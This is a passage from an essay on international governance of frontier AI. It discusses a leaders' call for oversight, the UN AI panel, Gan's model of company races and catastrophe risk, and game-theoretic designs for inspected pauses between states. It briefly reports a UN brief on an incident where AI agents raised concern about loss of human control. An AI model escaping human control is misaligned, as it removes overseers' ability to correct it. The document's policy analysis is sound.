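Twenty-two political leaders initially endorsed the Call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates also signed, so some latecomers do want rules for the most capable systems. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the initial signatories. The Call is not binding, and it leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds and what would happen after a developer crossed one.

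Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Latecomers may not find the comparison reassuring, because under the Non-Proliferation Treaty the agency's compulsory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open.

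In a declaration issued in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Latecomers would benefit from the warnings, but a company can keep this pledge without slowing down.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a place to discuss the subject, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence. Neither can bind states or companies, and the Assembly limited both to non-military AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

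The panel may still help latecomers judge whether a limit is a pretext. It published its first thematic brief on the day the Call appeared. According to Outlook India, the brief examined an incident involving AI agents and described a possible loss of human control as a concern for collective security. A government that can't test frontier models itself can more comfortably cite a UN panel than cite an American company, although the panel also depends on developers for much of its evidence.

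### Why audits leave the race in place

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tests whether an accord that made companies safer would also restrain them without a speed limit. The paper models three equal companies. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable, until its AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching that point sooner improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company with a year's lead over two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

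A catastrophe would destroy what all three companies own, but each considers only its own loss. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). If one rule covered all three companies and served their joint interest, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered *H* by at least 0.0025, which is what they lose by receiving their profits a month later. A racing company wants a much larger reduction,

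3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 = 0.0825,

or 33 times as much. The factor of 3 arises because each company ignores the losses of the other two, and the 0.075 is the value of better odds of winning the prize.

| Rule | Compute spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company almost stops its capability research | Rivals cut theirs to 35% | Not reported | 57% |
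| Every company spends 25% of its compute on safety | 75% | About 16 months | 54% |
| Common limit on research, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit on research, no maximum delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, the rule on safety spending shows the most that the accord's audits might achieve by making companies take more care. The rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. But each company still gains from being early, and safer development makes speed less risky, so all three put more compute into capability research. Gan's formula for completion dates implies they would finish about two months sooner than without the rule. If the companies spent the same 25 per cent on safety under a common limit on research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 per cent. Audits may therefore lower the danger for a latecomer without giving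 any sign that the leaders are holding back.

Restraint by one company achieves only about a quarter of what the common limit would. This supports executives who say they cannot slow down alone, but it also means latecomers should give little weight to a single company's promise to slow down.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53 per cent with two to 81 per cent with four or five. A leader could cite this as a reason to keep newcomers out, but binding the companies already in the race would weaken that case. In the model's main version, adding companies does not raise the total danger if all of them keep to a common limit. This result depends on the assumption that each additional company accounts for a smaller share of a fixed danger, and it would not hold if every new developer added a full new risk.

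Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common limit if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because none could get ahead by hurrying. Latecomers that want open models might welcome this finding, but real companies publish late and keep some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals who could read the results and people who might misuse them.

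The model cannot show how fast real companies would go without a race. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then chooses the strength of the commercial prize to produce that figure. He also assumes, as in his other papers, that the danger at full speed is 75 per cent. If it is 25 per cent, the common limit reduces it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller gain. If it is below about 12 per cent, no commercial prize can produce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though the questions were not specifically about development at full speed.

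The model makes two other simplifications that matter for latecomers. Each company keeps the same research share throughout, so none can respond when a rival pulls ahead. The companies also ignore the benefits that customers get from AI, so the common limit that is best for them may be slower than the one that countries needing better medical or farming tools would choose. The model's explanation of why audits do not slow a race is more convincing than any of its percentages, because the explanation depends only on companies gaining from being early.

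### Who goes first

States face the same problem as companies, but no government above them can impose a common rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes the problem using invented values for a leading country and a follower, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes for the country concerned.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Leader 2.5, follower 2.5 | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
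| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | Leader 1.0, follower 1.0 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. But each gains by advancing whatever the other does, so without inspections they both race and each get a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5. The leader won't stop unless the follower is bound too, and the follower won't sign first because it has seen what happened to the nuclear promise.

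Inspections can change this if a country that catches a rival cheating can resume its own programme in time. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of catching the follower is just enough to deter it at the start of a pause. The follower would then expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, from cheating, which is no better than keeping its promise. But a cheat would still succeed about two times in three, and few defence ministries would accept that. By Gan's formula, cutting the success rate to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times the most that either country would pay for in the example.

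An agreement is more fragile when the leader is slow to respond to cheating. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the example agreement lasts 10.9 months instead of 18.9. The threat to restart must also be believable, and the danger that makes an agreement worth having can make it less so. If an AI race is as dangerous as in Gan's main scenario, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat then becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

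Staged commitments reduce the risk of going first. In the table above, a country that pauses alone gets 0.6 instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.9. If the two countries divided the agreement into ten equal steps, and each could check the last step before taking the next, a country might lose only 0.19 if the other cheated. This works only if the stakes divide that way, and a secret programme that gained a decisive lead in one jump would defeat it. Early steps should therefore reveal information without giving up capability, such as declaring data centres and admitting inspectors.

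One possible sequence for AI would begin with declarations by the United States and China, which inspectors from several countries would check. On the same day, both countries would then stop new training runs above a common ceiling. Other states could agree to the ceiling at once, because it would not affect most of them for years and their duties would lapse if inspectors found that a leader had broken it. A country like Kenya would not have to give up anything before the leaders did, but China would have to give something up because it is only about six months behind the United States.

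China would probably want relief from chip controls in return. But in Gan's example, once the follower has as much compute as the leader, an agreement can begin only if monitoring costs about half what he assumes. The United States could therefore relax its controls gradually, as inspectors showed they could work at a reasonable cost. This would give Beijing a reason to help make inspections work, which it lacks under permanent controls.

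A treaty can also settle who signs first by taking effect only when enough states have joined. The Paris climate agreement required at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions, and it took effect less than a year after governments adopted it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires 44 named states to ratify it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so it is still not in force. An AI agreement would need both countries for the restraint to mean much, but naming many others would let any of them block it.

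Even a temporary pause could greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a joint 24-month pause with continued safety research lowers that risk from 80 to 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger continues until the follower finishes too, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 79 per cent.

### Whether the strong keep such promises

The main objection to all these designs is that powerful states keep their promises only while it suits them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, in 2023. China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, though China had joined the convention under which the tribunal ruled. A Kenyan negotiator would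 have no reason to expect these states to behave better over AI, which all three consider more important to their power than most of what those agreements covered.

Agreements with powerful states can still be useful, even though the objection is largely right about motives. Rich countries did stop making CFCs, and the United States did destroy its chemical weapons, because breaking those promises would have hurt them more than keeping them did. Latecomers can ask for terms that are easy to comply with and damaging to abandon. They can also refuse any duty that would continue after a leading state has left. They would then lose less if a leading state they had trusted later changed its mind.

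Most latecomers could not punish a leader by restarting a frontier programme, because they never had one. China could make that threat, and perhaps, in time, India could too. Others would need another way to apply pressure, and the most promising is access to their markets. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the Finnish and Norwegian initiative on these grounds. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He would rather the European Union and the United States enforce existing laws now, with fines in the billions and prison terms for executives.

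The European Union has some power to bind American developers without American consent, because its AI Act applies to large models sold in Europe wherever their developers are based. The EU cannot stop an American company from building a dangerous model for its own use or for the Pentagon, and Washington might retaliate with tariffs. Kenya's market is too small to put pressure on OpenAI, but the African Union's 55 members could adopt the same conditions for selling AI to their governments and refuse to buy from any developer that had not opened its data centres to inspectors.
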